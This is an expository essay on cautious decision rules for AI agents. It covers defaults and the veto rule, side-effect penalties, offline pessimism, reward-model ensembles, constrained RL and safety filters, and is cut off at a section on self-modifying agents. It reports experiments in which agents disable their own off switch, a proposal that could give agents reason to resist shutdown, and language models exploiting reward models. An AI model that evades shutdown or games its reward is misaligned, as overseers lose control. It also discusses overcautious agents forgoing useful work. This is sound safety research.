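An agent that follows the veto rule compares every action with a default, but the readings of its goal don't determine what that default should be. The more readings the agent has, the fewer actions the rule allows and the more often the agent falls back on the default. Whoever picks the default therefore has a large influence on what the agent does, just as the choice of disagreement point influences the outcome of bargaining.

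### Inertia in Bewley's theory

The veto rule's fallback comes from Bewley's inertia assumption, under which a decision maker keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Bewley wanted to express the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't.

An agent with incomplete preferences need not have inertia, since it could switch freely between unranked actions. But a forest agent that did so could move from Plant, which scores 6, 5 and −1 under the three readings of its goal, to Thin, which scores 10, −2 and −1, and then to careless planting, which scores 5, 4 and −2. Neither move lowers all three scores, but together they lower each score by one point. An agent with inertia moves only to actions that score at least as well under every reading, so no series of moves can leave it worse off under any of them.

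Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, derived a similar rule from the opposite direction. He assumed that people favour whatever they already have, added some standard conditions, and proved that such people behave as if they had a set of priors and left the status quo only for an option that was better under every prior. He also cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues that separates inertia from caution, in which people who started with a bet on unknown odds tended to keep it even when they could exchange it for a bet on known odds. Similarly, a forest agent whose default is thinning would keep thinning, even though thinning has the widest range of scores of the original three actions.

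Inertia differs from status-quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define in *The Reversal Test* (2006) as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service. A biased customer misjudges which option is better, whereas Bewley's decision maker keeps the status quo only because the options are unranked.

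A default can also carry information. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) suggest that an employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept the default contribution, assuming the form's designers made the most common choice the default. Gilboa and Wang (2019) later model a decision maker who keeps the status quo as long as the theory that it is best fits past cases better than any rival theory. If the forest's owner had considered planting for years and always decided against it, the agent would have some evidence for the soil reading, which it could include in its credences. A default that a programmer entered only because the software required one would not provide such evidence.

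### One forest, three defaults

The table shows each action's smallest gain over the default across the three readings, where a negative number is a loss.

| Default | Nothing | Thin | Plant | Choice under the veto rule | Credence-weighted average of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −2 | −1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Thin | −10 | 0 | −4 | Thin | 3.90 |
| Plant | −6 | −7 | 0 | Plant | 5.37 |

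The veto rule keeps the default in every row because each alternative loses something under at least one reading. Maximin gives the same results if the designer scores whichever action is the default as zero under every reading. This scoring turns maximin into a slightly stricter veto rule, though it may seem natural to designers who want to avoid arbitrary zero points.

A worse default can lead to a better result. Suppose the default is Fell, which clears the forest and scores −10 under every reading. Nothing, Thin and Plant all beat it under every reading, so the agent can choose among them. In one version of Ortoleva's model, the decision maker uses a single prior to choose among options that beat the status quo. He gives the example that having pet food as the status quo doesn't affect whether someone prefers a French or an Italian restaurant. Using its original credences as the prior,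 the forest agent would plant and average 5.37 points more than an agent whose default was to leave the forest alone.

The order in which the agent finds its options can matter too. Suppose it starts from Nothing, treats its latest choice as the new default, and could discover two schemes, one scoring 4, 1, 1 under the three readings and the other scoring 1, 4, 1. Both beat Nothing under every reading, but neither beats the other under all three, so the agent keeps whichever it finds first.

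### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing is often not a neutral default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing is likely to cause a crash. Choosing an earlier moment as the reference point may not help, because the car could already have been moving when the agent took over from a human driver.

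Leaving the forest alone can become dangerous even if the agent's job stays the same. Suppose beetles are spreading, and doing nothing now scores −50 for biomass, −30 for diversity and 0 for soil, compared with the forest's present condition. Spraying would stop the beetles and scores 0, 0 and −1. With Nothing as the default, the veto rule forbids spraying because it loses one point on soil, and the agent gives up about 39 points on average.

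Maximin correctly chooses spraying if scores are measured from the forest's present condition, because the lowest score is −1 for spraying and −50 for doing nothing. But if the designer measures scores from the default of doing nothing, spraying scores 50, 30 and −1, while doing nothing scores 0 in every case. The agent then does nothing, because the losses from waiting now count as benefits of spraying, and maximin compares only the lowest scores.

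### The precautionary principle

Lawyers have had a similar argument about how governments should regulate risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a strong principle that governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that the principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each creates risks. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe medicines but keep useful ones from people who need them. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

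Sunstein also uses the example of arsenic in drinking water. A stricter American limit was estimated to save anywhere from about five to more than a hundred lives a year, at a cost of over $200 million annually. Some researchers believe that expensive regulation harms health by making people poorer, and by one estimate that much spending could lead to as many as thirty deaths. High costs could also close local water systems and leave people with private wells that contain even more arsenic. Sunstein doesn't endorse any particular figure, but he argues that a principle triggered by possible harm applies to both the stricter limit and the existing one.

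The forest agent would be deadlocked too if it could take an action only when no alternative was better under any reading of its goal. Thin is better than Nothing for biomass, Plant is better than Thin for diversity, and Nothing is better than Plant for soil, so the rule would forbid all three. The veto rule avoids this deadlock only by exempting the default from the test.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance partly because people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and partly because they believe nature is benign. They notice the harm a new activity might do but overlook the benefits it might bring and the dangers already present. The unequal treatment of losses and gains is built into the veto rule. When Nothing is the default, the 1 point of soil lost by planting counts against planting, but the 6 points of biomass forgone by doing nothing don't count.

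In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature of the principle. In Sachs's version, governments restrict an activity that poses a serious threat until its proponent shows that the risk is acceptable. Legislators decide how much risk is acceptable, and it need not be zero. The restriction can be milder than a ban, such as a warning or a limit on where the activity takes place.

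He argues that legislators already make such choices without paralysis. All fifty American states forbid people to practise medicine without a licence, even though licensing limits the supply of doctors and could lead to deaths where doctors are scarce. Laws can also take account of the risks a ban creates. An international treaty bans the pesticide DDT but lets countries register to use it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The European Union bans the most worrying chemicals after a set date unless the manufacturer shows, among other things, that their benefits outweigh their risks.

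The opposite default can also cause paralysis. Under the American chemicals law in force when Sachs wrote, regulators had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and compare each restriction with less burdensome alternatives, and they could not get even asbestos off the market.

Sachs has a good answer to the charge that the principle gives no guidance, since naming a default breaks the deadlock. But the guidance comes from the people who choose the default and the standard of proof. The veto rule sets a standard close to the zero-risk one that Sachs rejects. A designer could instead let the forest agent leave its default for any action that raises the credence-weighted average by at least 3 points. The agent would then plant if its default were Nothing but keep thinning if its default were Thin, because planting would add only 1.47 points over thinning. The default would still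 matter, but the agent would always lose less than 3 points on average from a bad one. Unlike the veto rule, this standard requires credences.

Sachs concedes that some risks, such as natural disasters and contagious diseases, have no proponent who could carry the burden of proof. The beetles are such a risk. If the agent must justify spraying but nobody has to justify letting the beetles spread, the default is to let them spread.

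### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for whether someone favours the status quo without good reason. A person who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels of a quantity that can vary widely are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose safely raising human intelligence but would also oppose lowering it.

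The person may have a good explanation for preferring the status quo. For example, evolution has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body. Changing may also be too expensive, as adopting metric units might be for the United States, or the possible losses may far exceed the possible gains.

An agent whose default is Nothing refuses both to plant trees and to remove them. Of the three readings, only soil makes the present number of trees a local optimum. Planting would be an improvement under the diversity reading, and planting and thinning would each be an improvement under the biomass reading. The case for this default therefore rests on a reading with a credence of 0.02. Even under that reading, changing the number of trees is bad only because of the disturbance the work causes.

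Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test helps to separate those two objections. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the higher level of intelligence was never a good reason to oppose enhancement.

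Suppose a drought kills some of the forest's trees each year and the agent plants just enough to replace them. When the rain returns, the forest will grow denser without help. If the owner wouldn't want the agent to cut down the extra trees, a denser forest is acceptable, and only the disturbance from planting could justify leaving the forest alone.

The test puts the burden of explanation on the person defending the default, but it doesn't identify a better default. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The present state of things also deserves some respect because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, a point Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work on learning preferences.

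### Baselines in side-effect penalties

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents can build this respect for existing conditions into the reward. Many of their methods use the form

R(s) − λ · d(s, b),

where R(s) is the task reward in state s, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline does the work of a default. Researchers have tried three main kinds, each with its own failure.

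| Baseline | What it represents | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may interfere with changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own work after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this step on | The agent has no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions |

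With a starting-state baseline, an agent in a forest has a reason to stop trees from growing. With an inaction baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a diseased tree might save it and then cut it down, because the tree would have died if the agent had never acted.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

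Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to collect under auxiliary function i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The auxiliary functions resemble a list of readings, but the intended goal doesn't have to be among them. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking something makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

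They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could earn 1 point for its task, and lost 2 points in the researchers' evaluation, though not in its own reward, if it caused a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it
- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
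- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The default settings were 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions and a λ of 0.67. The agent learned the auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. Most versions then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Baseline | Side effects it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | None | Crate, person, off switch |
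| Full method | Stepwise inaction | None |
| Full method without planning | Stepwise inaction | Off switch |
| Penalty for decreases only | Stepwise inaction | Off switch |
| Starting-state version | Starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction version | Inaction | Vase |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method | Inaction | Off switch, vase |

The off switch was the hardest test because disabling it has a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which it can disable the switch. If it does so at the first step, a one-step comparison with doing nothing gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at the discount rate in the experiments, but the agent has to look ahead to find it. Penalizing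 only decreases also fails, because avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve.

Random auxiliary functions worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. When the penalty weight λ was small, the agent again pushed the crate into the corner, and when λ was above 1, it never finished a task that ended the episode. Finishing left it unable to earn any auxiliary reward, so the penalty was λ, which exceeded the reward of 1 for the task.

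These results come from tiny worlds in which doing nothing was never a side effect and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. They are better evidence that the baseline matters than that the method would be safe elsewhere, because the planning versions with different baselines failed different tests even though they had the same auxiliary values and the same λ.

### Problems that better baselines leave unsolved

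Lindner and colleagues argue that neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise one deals properly with an agent that undoes its own effects, which is bad when it puts the vase back on the belt but good in some other cases. In an example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door, so it has no incentive to close it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using the inaction baseline and continuing to reward the agent for a completed task, so that it wouldn't undo the task itself. But an agent that keeps collecting rewards also has a reason to resist being switched off.

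Better predictions can make paralysis worse. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small movement eventually changes many details, so an agent that could predict all those changes would receive a large penalty for almost anything it did. Lowering λ would let it move, but might also let it cause a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, averaged over outside disturbances. If a storm is about as likely either way, the agent receives little or no penalty for changing exactly when one arrives.

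A measure of change also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of the penalty's weight, λ, solves the problem, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one risks the toxic waste. The designer could weight effects differently, but would then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

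Even where a good λ exists, it can be hard to find safely. A designer might start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. But the range of values that are both safe and useful can be narrow, so a single step may skip it and take the agent from inaction to harmful behaviour.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer for feedback. This would combine a side-effect penalty with deference, but the agent would still need something safe to do while it waited, such as continuing to drive if it were controlling a moving car.

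## Measured losses from pessimism and safety constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have measured how much reward cautious agents give up. Nearly all of their experiments use a single fixed reward function as the goal. The agents are cautious about how the world works, about their estimates of an action's value, or about a limit the designer has written down. The results therefore don't measure how much an agent would lose by guarding against rival readings of its goal. They do help separate losses caused by caution itself from losses caused by implementing it poorly. The closest match to maximin over readings is an experiment in which several reward models score the same language model's answers.

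### Learning from fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records of past decisions and can't try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where an agent that experimented would make its early mistakes on real patients and students. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, an offline learner has no mentor to take over when it is unsure.

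The main difficulty is that the agent overestimates actions that rarely appear in the records. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. When the records contain few examples of an action, its estimate can be too high by chance, and the agent tends to choose such actions because it picks the highest estimate (the optimiser's curse). An offline agent can't discover its mistake by trying the action. The errors also spread, because the agent calculates the value of each state from the highest estimate in the next state.

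A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty, Γ, which is larger where there is less data. For a single decision, it ranks the actions by Q̂ − Γ instead of by the estimate Q̂. Over many steps, it subtracts the penalty in every update:

Q̂(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)] − Γ(s, a).

Here r̂ is the estimated immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

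Suppose a hospital's records contain 400 patients who took drug A, with a success rate of 0.70, and four who took drug B, with a success rate of 0.75. If the penalty Γ is 1/√n for a drug with n patients, the scores are 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for A and 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 for B. The pessimistic agent prescribes A, while an agent that trusted the estimates would prescribe B.

If each drug's true success rate is within Γ of its estimate, the pessimistic choice can be at most 2Γ(A), or 0.10, worse than drug A. For the other agent, the limit is Γ(A) + Γ(B), or 0.55. The pessimistic limit depends only on how well the records cover drug A, while the other agent's limit also depends on how well they cover the drug it chooses.

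Jiang and Xie extend this argument to long sequences of decisions. They describe how well the records cover a policy π by a number C_π, which is roughly the largest factor by which π reaches some combination of state and action more often than the records do. With n records, the guaranteed shortfall from a good policy π is proportional to

- √(max C / n) without pessimism, where max C is the largest value for any policy the agent might choose
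- √(C_π / n) with pessimism.

If an agent makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row and each sequence leads somewhere different, there are 1,048,576 possible paths, and max C is at least that large whatever the records contain. But if all the records follow one good path, C_π for that path is 1. A pessimistic agent therefore needs records that cover only one good policy, while the guarantee for an ordinary agent requires records that cover every policy.

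In one version of the method, the agent keeps every value function that fits the records within some tolerance. It scores each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This is maximin over value functions instead of readings of the goal. The important difference is that more records rule out more value functions, while more data about the forest would not rule out biomass, diversity or soil as what the owner meant.

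A pessimistic agent still misses the extra gains from a policy that is better but poorly recorded. If drug B's true success rate is 0.95, the cautious hospital loses 0.25 successes per patient, and it will never find this out by treating more patients with A.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of failure. When the records cover good behaviour poorly, pessimism makes the agent overcautious. An agent that describes situations by the wrong features can be confidently wrong however many records it has, and pessimism doesn't prevent this. The second failure resembles leaving the intended reading of a goal off the list of candidates. Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before deploying a learned policy, and to wait for more data if coverage is poor.

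### How much pessimism, and where

For several years, researchers tried to reduce the loss by making agents less pessimistic. In 2022, Lyu and colleagues, who developed mildly conservative Q-learning, argued that an offline agent needs some conservatism to find the best policy but should have as little as possible so that it can generalise to unfamiliar actions. In July 2026, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer asked in *Generalization in offline RL* whether this also holds when the agent acts in new environments, and concluded that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount.

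Their example is a simulated robot arm that must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. It trains with its shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and then has to work from any other point. Rotation doesn't change the task, so the correct values stay the same too. The researchers lowered the training values in two ways, only one of which treated rotated versions of a situation alike.

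Two theorems apply to very wide neural networks that learn from such values. If the penalties respect the symmetry and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, the agent will very probably act optimally in the new positions, however large the penalties are. Even mild penalties that break the symmetry can make the agent fail where a far more pessimistic agent with symmetric penalties succeeds.

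In tests with ordinary networks, the arm with symmetric penalties stayed close to optimal even when the pessimism was about ten times the maximum return. The arm with asymmetric penalties never did better, and got worse as the pessimism increased.

A similar effect appears in a single decision. Taking 100 points off the average score of every forest action would not change the expected-value choice, but taking 1.5 points off planting alone would make the agent choose thinning instead. A penalty can change this choice only if it differs between actions, so a designer who looks only at its size can miss its effect.

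Offline records seldom cover equivalent situations equally, so ordinary pessimism penalises some of these situations more than others without good reason. Weltevrede and colleagues found that the best remedy was to train the final policy to act alike in rotated versions of the same situation. This requires the designer to know the symmetry, and for a forest agent, working out which readings are equivalent is part of the problem.

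The right amount of pessimism also depends on what the agent does after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that learn from records and then continue learning by acting. Such agents often maximise r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the degree of pessimism.

The researchers trained policies with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return when the later task matched the recorded one, but the most optimistic policy did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings. A pessimistic policy stays where its predictions are reliable, which helps on a familiar task but may stop it from discovering what has changed.

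The proposed solution is to keep a pool of policies and let a second learning algorithm pick one at each step, based on the situation and the rewards so far. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this had the best average performance of the methods compared, especially on new tasks. It postpones the choice of λ until the agent has evidence, but the agent gets that evidence by trying its policies and observing rewards, and the forest agent receives no rewards.

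### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models would be harder to exploit than one. They used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that every answer had a "true" score they could check. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments, to predict the large model's choices. The five learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random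 starting values and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges.

They combined the scores R₁, …, R_k in three ways:

- mean: (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ
- worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ
- uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

An invented example shows how the choice of method matters. Suppose five reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5.

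| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disputed | 6, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.48 |

The mean favours the disputed answer because one model likes it very much. The other two methods favour the plain one.

In the first set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the program returned the one with the highest combined score. With accurate labels, all three methods raised the final true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the improvement was up to 70–75%. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not.

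The second set of experiments used reinforcement learning to change the language model itself. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model. This penalty had no noticeable effect on performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, and performance fell significantly.

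Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, this disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% during training on the uncertainty-weighted score. The language model that maximised the mean was learning to write answers that some of the reward models overrated.

Coste and colleagues had warned that worst-case scoring might reduce performance because it is conservative. In these tests it matched or beat a single reward model, which is encouraging for maximin. But two features of the experiment make paralysis unlikely. The language model always has to give an answer, so it has no default action. And the five reward models estimate the same thing, so a good answer will usually score well on all of them. If their scores conflict, at least one is wrong, whereas an action can increase biomass but harm diversity or soil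 even when all three are measured perfectly.

Worst-case scoring works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate a bad answer, but reward models trained on the same labels may share a mistake. The language model also had only 1.4 billion parameters, and Coste and colleagues called for tests with larger models and other datasets.

With uncertainty-weighted scoring, the forest agent would usually act. If it uses its credences as weights, planting has an average of 5.37 and a variance of 1.07, so planting scores higher than doing nothing for any λ below about 5. For mild caution, the rule is close to smooth ambiguity, with λ in place of θ/2.

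But the variance penalty lowers an action's score for good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose an action scored 100 for biomass and 0 for both diversity and soil. Its average would be 49 and its variance 2,499, so with a λ of 0.5 it would score about −1,200. The agent would do nothing, although the action is harmless under every reading and would pass the veto rule. Smooth ambiguity and maximin never rank such an action below doing nothing.

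### Reward and cost budgets

Designers can also set a limit directly. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step produces a reward and a cost, and the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit, d. A robot might earn reward for reaching a target and incur a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area. The cost counts only events that the designer has specified, unlike side-effect penalties that compare the world with a baseline.

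When a constrained agent earns less than an unconstrained one, the difference has two parts:

J* − J(π̂) = (J* − J*_d) + (J*_d − J(π̂)).

Here J* is the highest reward that any policy can earn, J*_d is the highest reward within the budget, and J(π̂) is the reward the trained agent earns. The first bracket is the loss due to the constraint, which no algorithm can avoid, and the second is the loss due to the algorithm. Experimenters rarely know J* or J*_d, but comparing several algorithms under the same budget gives some idea of the size of each loss.

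*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. CRAX is a collection of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. The researchers trained seven safety methods and an ordinary algorithm, PPO, which ignores costs. Each agent trained for 500 million steps with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode, and results are averaged over ten training runs. The table gives rewards on four of the easiest-level tasks, with costs in brackets. Its last two columns include only constrained methods that stayed within the budget.

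| Task | PPO | Highest reward within budget | Lowest reward within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal, avoiding hazards | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 (24.4) | 17.2 (19.9) |
| Walk a path, avoiding hazards | 8,262 (15.0) | 9,137 (16.2) | 877 (6.2) |
| Move forward under a low ceiling | 5,230 (20.2) | 4,848 (17.3) | 1,847 (4.9) |
| Run without exceeding a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 228 (3.1) |

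On the path and under the low ceiling, PPO stayed within the budget without being constrained to. The constraint ruled out none of PPO's behavior, so the low rewards in the last column are entirely due to the algorithms. On the path, one method earned about a tenth of PPO's reward while using a quarter of the budget.

The speed limit is different because the robot earns reward by running fast. If PPO's score is close to the highest possible, the constraint accounts for at most 2,933 points of the loss. The weakest method lost 5,148 points, so the algorithm caused at least 2,215 of them.

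The block-pushing task shows how easily experimenters can mistake a loss from poor tuning for a loss from safety constraints. Three of the methods initially earned between 25 and 34 in a shorter set of tests. Tomilin and colleagues then changed a single setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy and has nothing to do with safety. The same methods then earned between 81 and 82, while their costs remained within one unit of the budget.

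The new scores are also higher than PPO's 64.5, but the constraint may still have lowered performance. The researchers didn't tune PPO in the same way, and it might have improved too.

No method was best on all 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes the agent for each unit of cost and raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds the cost limit. It stayed within the limit on 23 combinations, more than any other method, but had the highest safe reward on only two. P3O had the highest safe reward on eight but exceeded the limit on seven. It also tended to learn faster and to exceed the limit more during training.

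On some of the hardest tasks, the agents came close to paralysis. In one, a six-legged robot had to walk with four of its feet off the ground. Five of the constrained methods scored between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, and incurred less than 2 units of cost against a limit of 25. Since the trained policies stayed so far below the limit, it can't directly explain why they were so poor. The limit may have discouraged the agents from trying the movements they needed to learn, or the task may be too hard for these algorithms.

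In the hardest version of the path task, agents that trained under the constraint from the start became too conservative and left much of their budget unused. Agents that first learned to walk without any constraint, and then learned to respect it, did better, which suggests that caution during learning can be the problem. But the same approach backfired for a robot arm that had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, where all but one of the methods went over budget.

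Tomilin and colleagues also varied the budget. For PPO-Lagrangian, tightening it from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained. These results come from one algorithm, so they don't show how much the best possible reward changed. But they suggest that a designer shouldn't use the reward lost under a loose limit to estimate the loss under a strict one.

### When the budget is zero

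A budget of 25 permits some violations, which makes sense when a violation means wear on a machine but not when it means a collision with a person. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested algorithms on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark with a budget of zero. The table shows results for their own method, SB-TRPO, and two older ones. The percentages are the shares of episodes with no violations.

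| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 2.4 (68%) | −1.5 (86%) | 7.2 (15%) |
| Car robot, reach goals | 2.1 (66%) | −0.89 (82%) | 6.1 (15%) |
| Point robot, push a block | 0.43 (79%) | −1.6 (77%) | 0.18 (67%) |
| Car robot, push a block | 0.53 (71%) | −1.4 (93%) | −0.03 (47%) |

CPO was the safest of the three methods on three of the four tasks, but its average reward was negative on all four. The robots earn reward by moving towards a goal and lose it by moving away, so standing still would score about zero, which is better than CPO's robots did. A related method, C-TRPO, also earned negative rewards on every task.

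Wagner and colleagues trace the problem to how CPO recovers from a violation. When its policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO stops optimizing reward and makes whatever small change reduces cost fastest. With a limit of zero, the policy is nearly always in violation, so the agent spends much of its training in recovery.

In a small example, an agent can enter a room where one action is harmful and another is safe and rewarding. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But in CPO's recovery phase, the agent reduces harm partly by entering less often, and its chance of entering never rises above its starting value. If it started with a 50% chance of entering, it can never earn more than half the best reward.

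SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible reduction in cost (75% in the experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with finitely many states and actions, approaches the highest reward available at the lowest achievable cost. At 100%, the method becomes CPO and loses the reward guarantee. Maximum caution at each step can therefore lead to a worse final policy that is no safer.

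The experiments don't show how much reward an agent must give up to meet a budget of zero violations, because no method met that budget on the four hard tasks. SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of its episodes when the robots had to reach goals. On an easier task, in which a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, CPO earned a reward of 880 with no measured violations, and SB-TRPO earned 860. A zero-violation budget therefore doesn't always make CPO ineffective.

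Loosening the older methods' limit to a budget of 15 was not a good remedy either. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning much more. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe.

### Safety filters

A separate program, called a safety filter, can check each action before the agent takes it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, the agent loses no long-run performance beyond what the safety constraint itself requires.

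The designer specifies the failures that must never happen. The safe set contains every state from which the agent can avoid those failures forever. A car moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall is outside the safe set, even though it has not crashed yet. A perfect filter replaces any action that might take the agent out of the safe set and leaves every other action alone.

The agent trains and acts with the filter in place. The filter replaces unsafe actions and never changes safe ones, so the agent can follow any safe policy but no unsafe one. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will therefore find the best safe policy here, even if it is given no information about the filter.

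The theorem assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that the rules of its world don't change, and that a perfect filter exists. Exact methods for calculating such a filter become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the robots' observations in Safety Gymnasium have more than 40. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate one.

Two versions of the filter were tested on a simulated car. The first used a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The second simulated the car taking the proposed action and then trying to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the second filter had no violations, and the first had fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the agents without filters.

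On one task, in which the car had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall, the second filter also made learning faster because it stopped the agent from wasting its experience on crashes. CPO's caution, by contrast, got in the way of learning.

These results are better evidence about algorithms than about constraints, because the best routes in both tasks stayed mostly clear of the walls and obstacles, so safety required little sacrifice. The second filter also relied on a simulator and on a stationary car being safe. It may not be safe to stop a car on a highway or to do nothing about a forest full of beetles.

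A filter that is too strict causes a loss of its own. Suppose the owner will accept up to one point of soil damage, so planting is permitted. A filter that overestimated the damage would still block planting, and the agent would lose an average of 5.37 points that a better filter would recover.

Under the veto rule, with Nothing as the default, the constraint itself causes the same 5.37-point loss, so neither a better filter nor better training can recover any of it.

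## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep a cautious rule

An agent can recover the 5.37 points that the veto rule loses in the forest only by changing the rule. If it can edit its own code or build a successor, it could make that change itself. But if it judges the new rule by the old one, it usually has no reason to switch.

### Judging a rewrite by the present rule

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts: something it does in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. They compare three ways of valuing the future:

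| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts its future actions from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
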